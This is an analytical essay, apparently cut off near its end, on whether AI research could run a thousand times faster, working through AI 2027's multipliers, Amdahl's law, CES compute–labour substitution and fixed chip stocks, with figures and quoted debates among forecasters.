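# Limits on very large speedups of AI research: computing power, human data and tasks where models lag

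## What is being sped up when AI research runs a thousand times faster?

Frontier AI research is the work a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do to make each new generation of the most capable AI models. Models now write code for this research, produce some of the training data and help interpret the results, and the companies intend to automate more of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Better AI systems could then do the research that leads to still better ones, and some forecasters expect this loop to run very fast. In the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI research is moving about 2,000 times faster by December 2027 than people could manage alone. We need to know what that figure measures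 before asking what might prevent such a speedup.

### One cycle of research

A research cycle starts with an idea, say that a model would learn more from the same text if the hard passages came last. Somebody chooses to test this idea before others, designs an experiment, and writes and debugs the code. The experiment trains one small model with the change and another without it. Somebody watches for signs of failure during training, compares the two models at the end, and decides whether to drop the idea, alter it or try it at a larger scale. Ideas that survive a few rounds go into the large training run that produces the company's next model. Tests of the finished model in coding, mathematics and other areas show where it falls short, which suggests new ideas.

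*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that gives the speeds used in AI 2027, describes what a month of this might look like. The big training run uses most of the company's chips. The research teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with even smaller ones in between to catch bugs. The chips are seldom idle, because one team's experiment runs while another team writes code.

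AI systems help with some of these steps much more than with others. Coding agents have improved a great deal. In one early experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. There is little evidence on how well AI systems monitor large training runs.

The cycle uses research labour, computing power (compute) and data. Research labour is the thinking and engineering, whether people or AI systems do it. It includes the expert judgement needed to choose experiments and interpret them, which people in the field call research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research taste to be harder to automate than coding. Researchers use compute to test ideas (experiment compute), to produce the final models (training compute) and to run models after training, including any AI systems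 that do research (inference compute). All three uses draw on the same stock of chips. Models learn from data, and researchers also need it for their tests.

Labour could become the most plentiful item on this list. In the scenario, 5 per cent of the leading company's compute in 2027 is enough to run about 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, but adding copies does not add chips for testing their ideas.

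### Software progress

AI models improve when developers use more computing power and data, or better software, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). GPT-3 is an example of using more computing power and data, since it was more or less a larger GPT-2. "Software" here means nearly everything apart from the chips: the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the methods for getting good data, and the scaffolding, meaning the extra programs that let a trained model use tools or work in several steps.

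Software progress means getting the same capability from less training compute or data, or getting more capability from the same amount. The first kind is easier to measure. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. For language models, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between one estimate of eight months and another of around four. The second kind may well matter more, but nobody has a good unit for the difference between GPT-3.5 and the ChatGPT that OpenAI made from it.

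### Task speed, researcher uplift and the progress multiplier

People who say that AI makes research "ten times faster" may mean any of three quantities, which can differ widely. In an invented example, a researcher has a project that takes ten working days. She spends four days writing code, four waiting for the experiment to run, and two reading the results and deciding what to do next. A new AI system then raises the speed on one task, writing code, by a factor of 100, so those four days shrink to about twenty minutes.

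Her project now takes six days. If she starts other projects during the wait, only the reading and deciding take up her time, and she can complete nearly five times as many projects as before. Her researcher uplift, which is how many times more one researcher gets done with AI help than without it, is therefore nearly five. But all her colleagues have the same system, and together they now want five times as many experiments from chips that were already fully used. Unless someone finds more chips or gets more out of each experiment, the company learns about as much per month as it did before. The progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities advance with AI help than without it, stays close to one.

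The case is extreme, because fast and plentiful coding does help a company to get more out of its experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland try to estimate by how much. They too suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster, and list what would follow:

- The company can give all its chips to the most important project for a while without leaving them idle between runs (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times).
- Teams can redesign their experiments to run at a smaller scale (1.2 to 2 times).
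- They can catch bugs beforehand and stop hopeless runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- They can test more in a single run (1.1 to 1.5 times).

They also include a possible loss of up to a fifth, because copies of one AI system share its blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to a forecast of 5 and call a guess. Typing speed contributes almost nothing to this forecast. The gains come from better use of the same chips, and the rest of the factor of 100 is lost because faster coding doesn't speed up the steps that don't involve coding, a pattern known as Amdahl's law.

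The same speedup figure can therefore describe very different situations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in employee productivity.

The multiplier also needs a baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine two versions of the same company, neither of which can add much compute. One uses AI freely in its research. The other can use AI only in fixed roles, such as generating synthetic data (training data written by AI) or serving as the subject of an experiment. If the second company needs five weeks for what the first does in one, the multiplier is 5. This definition counts only software progress. Roughly half of present progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI researchers would not speed up in the same way, so they estimate that overall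 progress accelerates by about half as much. A software multiplier of 2,000 would then speed up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1,000.

Nobody can observe how the company would perform without AI, so a measurement needs another baseline. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of overall progress from before AI contributed much, provided that the increase is plausibly due to AI. That past rate is on record, but people still have to argue about how much of the change AI caused.

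### Where a factor of 1,000 comes from

A year has about 8,766 hours, so at 1,000 times the unaided pace, a year of progress takes 8.8 hours and a decade takes under four days. If software efficiency now doubles every six months, at that speed it would double about every 4.4 hours.

AI 2027 gives a speedup multiplier for each of four milestones, which are levels of AI ability. The last column converts each multiplier into how long a year's worth of unaided software progress would take at that speed.

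| Milestone | What the system can do | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | One year's progress takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers | March 2027 | 5 | 73 days |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers | August 2027 | 25 | 15 days |
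| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the distance between the best and the median | November 2027 | 250 | 35 hours |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceeds the best humans at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 | 4.4 hours |

The second milestone is broader than its name suggests. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecasters explained that the definitions should cover everything any researcher or engineer at these companies does to make AI better at AI research. A system that lacked one important part of the job would not qualify.

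The 5 comes from the breakdown above. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied a similar breakdown to the superhuman AI researcher, they got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They chose 25 after two other methods gave 26 and 24. The first method assumes researchers who work 30 times faster and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour they work. Extrapolating from informal polls, the forecasters guess that this leaves a speedup of about 7. They multiply by 3 for the extra workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, then take off about half for lack of diversity. The second method starts from estimates by five current or former employees of frontier companies of how fast progress would go with 30 sped-up AI copies of every member of staff. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times.

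Above that point, the numbers depend on research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best people rather than at the median. The median answer was about six times, of which a little over three came from choosing experiments better. The superintelligent researcher is defined as two such steps above the best human, so they multiply 25 by roughly ten. They then multiply by a further eight, which they had lowered to allow for diminishing returns, to reach 2,000.

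The thousandfold figure is extrapolated from a small survey about differences between human researchers to a level far beyond the human range. It may still be right. The survey shows no sign that returns to better judgement flatten out near the top, and the forecast openly relies on intuition because there is no evidence for anything firmer. But the method gives 417 or 25 for the same system, depending on how the calculation is done, so it is too imprecise to distinguish 2,000 from 200.

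AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the forecasters expected less speedup from AI before then. In November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace, Lifland and colleagues again thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. A doubling is evidence about these dates, but it is very weak evidence about whether research could speed up by factors in the hundreds.

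### How long a speedup can last

A multiplier measures the speed of research at a given moment, and a high speed may last only an afternoon. To sustain a 1,000-fold speedup for a week, research has to make as much progress in that week as it would make unaided in about nineteen years, which requires several things at once.

For AI research to run a thousand times faster, its inputs must not hold it back. Every 8.8 hours, experiments on the company's chips must yield as much knowledge as they ordinarily would in a year, whether through more runs, smaller runs or better-chosen ones. If the work needs new data from people or the physical world, that data must arrive a thousand times faster, or the researchers must find a way to do without it. Improvements also have to reach the AI systems that do the research. Forethought notes that training each new generation could take months. At this pace,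 research would advance as much during a three-month training run as it would in 250 years without AI's help.

There must also be enough improvements left to discover. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention two assumed limits on how much more efficient AI software could become than today's. The limit is a factor of 10,000 in the default settings of a model by the research group Epoch AI, and a factor of a trillion in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the first is far too low. If efficiency doubled every four and a half hours, software would reach the first limit in two and a half days and the second in about a week.

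That calculation makes the sceptic's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because it leaves out new capabilities and treats a year of unaided progress as a fixed quantity, when ideas get harder to find. In the forecast, people working without AI would need about 4 years to get from the first milestone to the second, another 19 to reach the third and another 95 to reach the last. As those intervals lengthen, a multiplier of 1,000 produces less improvement per day, and it could persist long after capabilities had stopped improving quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the multiplier must level off at some point. Their best guess is well above 1,000, though they add that the story would be much the same if it levelled off at 1,000.

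### Software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software while the hardware stays roughly fixed. Forethought uses a toy model to show when progress accelerates. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, the next doubling comes sooner still, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months, though in reality physical limits would intervene. Progress accelerates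 only if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

Acceleration in this sense is different from speed. Forethought also gives an example of a fizzle in which the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. An explosion can start at a modest pace and reach a limit while the multiplier is still in the tens.

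## Why would a small unaccelerated step cap the whole speedup?

When most of a job gets much faster, the part that stays slow soon takes up nearly all the time. Computer designers faced this problem in the 1960s when they considered how much faster a program would run on many processors at once. The computer architect Gene Amdahl (1967) doubted that the gain would be large in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, because some instructions have to run one after another. He estimated that these made up about 40 per cent of the instructions real programs executed, and attributed them to data housekeeping. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it to a third of its size. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he concluded that parallel machines could speed up a program by at most five to seven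 times.

### Amdahl's law

Take a job that lasts one unit of time. A fraction p of the work gets s times faster, and the remaining 1 − p takes as long as before. The accelerated part now lasts p/s, so the whole job lasts (1 − p) + p/s. The speedup S is the old time divided by the new one:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which it can never exceed. Saylor Academy, a provider of online courses, gives the example of a program that can run 95 per cent of its work in parallel. The program can run at most 20 times faster, however many processors it uses.

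The same arithmetic applies to research in which AI leaves a small share of the work untouched.

| Share of the work untouched | Ceiling on the overall speedup | Overall speedup if the rest runs 1,000 times faster | Speed the rest needs for 1,000 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20 | out of reach |
| 1% | 100 | 91 | out of reach |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 | infinite |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 667 | about 2,000 times |
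| 0.01% | 10,000 | 909 | about 1,100 times |

To be 1,000 times faster, a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year would have to do all that work in two hours. If 0.05 per cent of the work isn't sped up, that part takes one of the two hours, and the other 1,999 hours of work must be done about 2,000 times faster to fit into the hour that is left. If 0.1 per cent isn't sped up, which could be a single two-hour meeting about how to allocate chips, that part takes both hours and leaves no time for the rest.

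A small speedup is almost no guide to the maximum possible speedup. If AI doubles the speed of all the work it can accelerate, a company with 5 per cent of its work unaccelerated gets 1.9 times faster overall, and one with 0.1 per cent unaccelerated gets 2.0 times faster. Nobody could tell the two companies apart from their progress, although the first company's speedup can never exceed 20 times and the second's could approach 1,000 times.

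The formula also works when steps speed up by different amounts, as real ones do. Each step takes its old time divided by its own speedup. For the whole process to run 1,000 times faster, these new times must add up to a thousandth of the old total. A step that used to take 1 per cent of the time has to get at least 10 times faster, and one that took 20 per cent has to get at least 200 times faster. A large step that runs 50 times faster can limit the overall speedup more than a tiny one that doesn't speed up at all.

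### Compute and labour in one formula

Amdahl's law describes steps that somebody has to carry out in full. Inputs are often more flexible than that. A team short of chips can think longer about which experiment to run, and a team with plenty of chips can try more things and think less. Economists describe such trade-offs with the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

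Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour and Y is the amount of research they produce together. K and L are measured relative to today's levels, so all three start at 1. The weight α is how much compute matters at the start. With α = 0.5, 1 per cent more of either compute or labour raises Y by half a per cent.

The parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), the Cobb–Douglas form. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions, and extra labour without extra chips adds nothing. Many economists instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

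The ceiling is the value Y approaches as L grows without limit while K stays at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by an ever larger number, so the labour term vanishes and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32. It rises to 2^10, or 1,024, at ρ = −0.1, and there is no ceiling at ρ = 0.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on Y | Y with 1,000 times the labour | Y with a million times the labour |
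|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 | 24 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 | 109 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 32 | 1,000 |

All rows use α = 0.5 and today's compute. The row for ρ = −1 is Amdahl's law, where α is the unaccelerated share and L is the speed of the rest.

The columns to the right of the ceilings matter at least as much as the ceilings, which attract most of the attention in this debate. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, but a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research by only about 10 at ρ = −0.2 and about 18 at ρ = −0.1. To multiply research by 1,000 at ρ = −0.1, the company would need roughly 10^26 times today's labour, which no company will have. Even at ρ = 0, where nothing caps Y, a thousandfold increase in research takes a millionfold increase in labour. Ordinary diminishing returns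 to labour would therefore be enough to justify scepticism about the factor of 1,000, even without a hard ceiling.

The ceiling is very sensitive to α. At ρ = −0.2, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from about 410 to 6. Forethought, however, sets α to 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important than ρ. Nobody has measured either parameter well for AI research, and estimates of ρ from other industries vary widely.

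Y also covers only the amount of research done, which is an input to capability gains. Forethought treats Y as the pace of software progress, which is reasonable at a given moment if twice the research brings twice the progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models the rate of improvement as research output multiplied by a term that depends on how far the technology has already come. If ideas get harder to find, that term shrinks, and a company with Y stuck at 32 would improve less each month while still doing 32 times as much research as before.

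### The objection to AI 2027

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman used this arithmetic to dispute the forecast of a 2,000-fold speedup. He argued that AI research includes much besides designing, running and analysing experiments, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs, testing for safety and trying a model out to see how it feels. Coding, legal analysis and business planning may each need their own way of producing training data and judging the results, probably with help from experts in the field. Some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. If nobody can reliably grade a model's output on a subjective task, faster work elsewhere will not improve the model much at that task.

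In the discussion below the essay, he gave a numerical example. Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 per cent of the work. AI systems are vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and hardly better or even worse at the last 10. Those 10 make up at least 1 per cent of the work, so research can speed up by at most 100 times.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this leaves out how fast AI systems think. The forecast's superhuman AI researcher runs at 30 times human speed, so it would finish the 10 difficult activities in a thirtieth of the time even if it were only as good as people at them and extra copies didn't help. That raises the ceiling on the speedup from 100 to 3,000. He added that by the time research is running 1,000 times faster in the forecast, the systems run at 100 times human speed.

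Faster thinking speeds up every cognitive step, including those at which the system has no particular talent, so AI researchers differ from the extra processors that Amdahl had in mind. But if every step runs 30 times faster and nothing else changes, research runs only 30 times faster. If the 10 difficult activities, which make up 1 per cent of the work, run 30 times faster, the other 99 per cent would have to run nearly 1,500 times faster for research as a whole to run 1,000 times faster. Most of that speedup would have to come from many copies working at once or from better decisions. Even at 100 times human speed, steps that gain only from speed could make up no more than a tenth of the original work if research is to run 1,000 times faster.

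Running many copies also doesn't automatically make research fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that even if research effort keeps growing, it may not be possible to use it all at once. Thirty times as many researchers working 30 times as fast provide 900 times as much labour, but if each step depends on the last, they finish the work only 30 times as fast.

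Newman answered that speed and numbers may not help when quality matters most. A large number of fast AI systems that choose experiments badly might be worth little, and people would still have to choose the experiments. Greenblatt replied that such a system would not count as a superhuman AI researcher, since that milestone covers the whole job. He argued that once AI reaches it, there are no human-only research tasks left to slow it down.

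Newman (2025) accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He withdrew the expectation that Amdahl's law would limit research after each milestone, and said that he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach. The agreement is largely about definitions. If a milestone requires AI to have no weak skills, a skill that AI is slow to learn delays the milestone, which then arrives later than forecast. For predicting how fast research will go in a particular year, this is much the same objection. The original objection still fully applies to the superhuman coder, which by definition does only part of the job.

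The definition covers skills, but some slow steps are not skills. Greenblatt imagines copying the 1,000 best mathematicians a billion times each and running the copies at 1,000 times human speed, assuming that mathematics needs no computing power. He expects that progress would be more than 1,000 times faster. He argued that if anything prevents the same result in AI research, it must be compute, and that the sceptic has to show that researchers cannot find a way round it. In his revised doubts, Newman asks whether such speedups are possible with relatively fixed supplies of compute, human experts and data that AI cannot produce. He wrote that a speedup of 2,000 leaves no room for even very minor problems unless the AI systems can remove or avoid them.

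One commenter on Newman's follow-up tried to make the large numbers more intuitive by reversing them. An AI company with only 300 employees, all of average ability for the wider field and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal, would surely fall far behind OpenAI even with the same chips. The commenter argued that if worse researchers can slow a company down that much, better ones should be able to speed it up by a similar amount. The comparison is good evidence that researchers matter but weak evidence about the upper limit, because Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt that the two effects are similar in size. If 5 per cent of the time goes on waiting that researchers cannot affect, slowing them by a factor of 100 makes the company 95 times slower, but speeding them up by the same factor makes it only 17 times faster.

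### Getting by with less of the slow step

The ceiling of 1/(1 − p) is based on the assumption that each unit of progress still needs as much of the slow step as before. People who expect large speedups dispute this assumption more often than the arithmetic.

Extra work of one kind can sometimes replace work of another. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI system that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at implementing them. In their example, implementation takes half of the researchers' time and doesn't speed up, so a simple use of Amdahl's law caps the overall speedup at 2. But if better choices make each experiment three times as valuable, the company needs only a third as many for the same progress, and the cap rises to 6.

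Newman responded that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each activity. Each argument holds for some activities. Gains in choosing and running experiments do multiply each other, since a well-chosen experiment yields more information for the same effort. But choosing experiments well does not shorten the safety tests on a finished model, and if those tests are the slow step, the gain is lost. Newman also thinks that good judgement about experiments will arrive well after AI systems can implement them, which would mean that better-chosen experiments could not make up for slow steps in the early stages.

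Sometimes the delay comes from a habit of the old workflow, such as dividing the chips among teams. Giving the best team all of the chips instead of a fifth might now make its project only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that with near-instant coding, the same change would make the project about five times faster. The gain comes from using the chips in a different order, since each chip works no faster than before.

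Sometimes a slow step can be avoided altogether. A comment on Newman's essay imagined evolution as a sceptic, sure that humans could never build an aircraft 50,000 times heavier than the biggest bird within a thousand years, because some parts of the process always take millions of years. Human engineers used methods that skipped those parts instead of speeding them up. An AI system might likewise ignore any research method that needs months of experiments and see how far it can get with very small models. Newman didn't rule this out, but he pointed out that the systems in question would be far from all-powerful. They would have gaps of their own, and tests on small models might improve some abilities but not others.

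The history of parallel computing is somewhat encouraging for the optimists. Engineers eventually got high efficiency out of machines with very many processors, largely by giving them bigger problems in which the sequential part did not grow along with the rest. Amdahl's formula still held, but the sequential share was smaller because people chose work that suited the machines.

Forethought expects something similar in AI research. The CES function treats research as only as strong as its weakest link, but there may be several routes to better AI, and only one has to work. Some rely on small experiments, others on better scaffolding or on data that the models help to produce. An influx of AI researchers might achieve little at first and much more once the company has reorganised around cheap labour. Economists have used this kind of delay to explain why labour and capital seem easier to substitute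 for each other over decades than from one year to the next. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks. That is plausible for changes to code and experimental design, but less so for anything that requires more buildings, chips or people. The argument also needs at least one route to be free of every serious bottleneck, which cannot be established by listing routes.

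### One slow step in two workflows

Suppose that a company is training a model to give better legal advice. Each round of improvement takes 100 hours. For 99 of them, people design a change, write the code, train the model and analyse the results. In the last hour a senior lawyer reads the new model's answers and decides whether they are any better. AI systems then take over the 99 hours and get through them 10,000 times faster. (Assume for the sake of the example that chips are no constraint.)

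If every round still needs an hour of the lawyer's time, the AI systems finish their part in 36 seconds and wait for her. A round takes an hour and 36 seconds, and the speedup is 99. Making the AI systems a million times faster would raise the speedup only to just under 100.

The company then changes the procedure. AI systems grade the answers using a checklist based on the lawyer's past verdicts, and she reads the answers of only every fiftieth model. The grading triples the time the AI work takes, to 107 seconds a round. Her hour, spread over 50 rounds, adds another 72 seconds. A round now takes about three minutes on average, and the speedup is about 2,000. The ceiling on the speedup has risen from 100 to 5,000, even though she reads no faster than before.

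The speedup depends on how good the checklist is. If it is only a rough guide, and each round brings a tenth of the real improvement it used to, the speedup falls to about 200. If the model just learns to satisfy the checklist, so that only the rounds the lawyer sees bring any improvement, the speedup is about 40, and the company was better off with the old procedure. Hiring 50 lawyers would be safer, but it helps only if the company can run 50 rounds in parallel. If each round builds on the lawyer's verdict on the previous one, only one lawyer can work at a time.

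### When the cap holds

Suppose a slow step took a fraction f of the time in the old workflow. If the step itself becomes k times faster, and a unit of progress now needs n times as much of it as before, the whole speedup is at most k/(nf), provided the company cannot run several instances of the step at once. The familiar ceiling of 1/f is the case where k and n are both 1. Fast thinking raises k, while substitution and rearrangement lower n. If the step turns out to be dispensable, n is zero and the cap disappears.

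Jones's model, in which a laboratory keeps moving its budget to wherever it does the most good, leads to the same condition. If research tasks must be done in strictly fixed proportions, his formula becomes Amdahl's law, with shares of spending in place of shares of time. If one task can partly make up for another, the limit on the speedup is higher. In the CES function, the corresponding condition is that ρ stays below zero after the company has tried every other way of working, because a value measured under the old workflow describes only that workflow.

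A slow step therefore caps the speedup if and only if each unit of progress requires some minimum time on that step, even under the best workflow anyone can find. A 1,000-fold speedup would fit a year's worth of unaided progress into about 8.8 hours, so a step rules it out if that progress requires at least 8.8 hours of the step in sequence, however clever and numerous the researchers are.

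## How does a fixed stock of computing power slow research?

A fixed stock of chips can slow research in two ways. A company may have too few chips to run all the experiments its researchers want, or a single run may take too long even when it uses every chip the company owns. Extra labour doesn't directly solve either problem.

### Three uses of one stock

An AI company needs its chips for experiments, large training runs, the AI systems that do research, and serving customers. Most chips can do any of these jobs, so an hour of chip time used for one is unavailable for the others.

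The latest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. At most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers, and at least 66 per cent on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Customers wanted more than the company could supply, so the chips used for research could have earned money. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the research portion.

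The best evidence on that division is older. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, though MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips stand idle between experiments, and some jobs fail.

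None of these estimates separates out the compute AI systems use to do research, which would grow most if AI took over the work. Forethought calculates that a company with enough chips to train a frontier model can afterwards use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years probably millions. But the first systems to match human experts may reach that level by thinking for a very long time. If a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

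Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the chips used for experiments. Suppose that AI does all the research labour, and that a company uses 5 per cent of its research chips to run AI researchers and 95 per cent for their experiments. Raising the AI researchers' share to 50 per cent gives the company ten times the labour, which alone would make progress 3.5 times as fast. But the experiments lose nearly half their chips, so progress is only 2.7 times as fast. In this model the best share for the AI researchers is 55 per cent. Beyond that, adding more of them slows progress, because the loss of chips for experiments outweighs the extra labour.

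### Why treat the stock as fixed?

AI companies are adding chips quickly. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Newer chips also do more with the same power, so the company's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter of 2026 were four times those of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).

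Even if a company quadruples its stock of chips every year, the stock grows slowly compared with a thousandfold speedup in research. It grows by 12 per cent in a month and by just under 3 per cent in a week. At 1,000 times the unaided pace, a year's worth of progress would take 8.8 hours. The stock would grow by 0.14 per cent in that time, whereas it ordinarily quadruples over a year of progress.

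A company in the middle of such an episode could not quickly gain computing power by ordering new chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of the chips in its current contracts will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. Taking over chips that are already running would be quicker, but a company can do it only once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so acquiring all the rest would have multiplied its stock by seven to ten. AI researchers might also design better chips and help to build the factories, but they could hardly do so within a few weeks.

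Assuming a fixed stock makes much less sense for a modest speedup. If research runs at two or five times its old pace for a year, the stock may quadruple in the meantime. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI), the blogger thezvi quotes a recent finding by METR. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that assessment. Anthropic was moving at about twice its earlier pace while its stock grew fast, and Tadepalli thinks the growth explains much of the speedup. The finding supports the expectation that the doubled pace will continue, but it doesn't show how research would go if the stock stopped growing.

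### Runs that take too long

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't always make a single training run finish sooner. Training is a long series of small corrections to a model, and each correction starts from the result of the one before, so even a company with plenty of compute may have to wait for a run to finish.

Suppose that each year's worth of progress needs one 90-day training run that nobody can shorten. Only about four runs fit into a year, so the progress multiplier cannot exceed about 4, even if every other step takes no time. Smaller runs also limit the multiplier when each depends on the result of the last. The table gives the time left for a 90-day training run and for a week-long experiment if every step keeps its present share of the schedule.

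| Multiplier | A 90-day run must take | A week-long experiment must take |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 days | 34 hours |
| 25 | 3.6 days | 6.7 hours |
| 250 | 8.6 hours | 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 2,000 | 1.1 hours | 5 minutes |

A company could give the large run more than its present share, but at a multiplier of 1,000 the run would have to end within 8.8 hours even if it filled the whole schedule.

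In Forethought's study of the software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms can shorten training runs. In their example, a run takes two months, and researchers then make training 30 times more efficient. The company can use a factor of three to shorten the next run and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. If it can keep making each run somewhat shorter than the last, the length of a run shrinks towards zero.

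If every generation in this example brings another factor of 30 and the company always splits it in the same way, the runs take 60 days, then 20, then just under 7, and the sixth run takes about six hours. All the runs together, however many there are, take less than 90 days. So a long first run need not prevent an explosion, though Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay one.

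To reach the sixth run in this example, however, researchers must make training about 24 million times more efficient. That is well within the higher of the two limits on software efficiency mentioned earlier, a factor of a trillion. Under the lower limit, a factor of 10,000, the gains run out while a training run still takes about three days, which would hold the multiplier to about 120 if each year's worth of progress needed one run. Shorter runs would also allow very fast research only if the research between runs were already very fast, because researchers must find each factor of 30 by the time the current run ends. At today's rate of one doubling every six months, a factor of 30 takes about two and a half years. Finding it within the first 60-day run means working 15 times faster than that, and finding the last one during the fifth run, which lasts 18 hours, means working about 1,200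 times faster.

On a fixed stock of chips, shorter training runs must also be smaller. A two-hour run does about a thousandth of the calculation of a 90-day run, so training must become about 1,000 times more efficient to produce an equally good model in that time. That is five years of software progress at the rate achieved without AI's help. A company can use an efficiency gain to train faster or to train a better model, but any part used for speed can't also improve the model. A company that relies on short runs may also miss abilities or methods that work only at large scale.

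The length of a training run is partly a business decision. Companies weigh the benefit of finishing early against the price of chips and the chance that chips will soon be cheaper. If models went out of date within days, nobody would train one for three months. Eth and Davidson add that researchers might improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through better scaffolding, short rounds of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or direct changes to its parts. They accept that these methods may not be enough to sustain progress. They make a good case that long runs need not stop progress from accelerating, but it is weaker as a defence of the 1,000-fold speedup, because a delay of even a day in every cycle would rule that out.

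### What five researchers expected from 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five AI researchers about this question. Kokotajlo and Lifland later used the same researchers' estimates to check their multiplier of 25.

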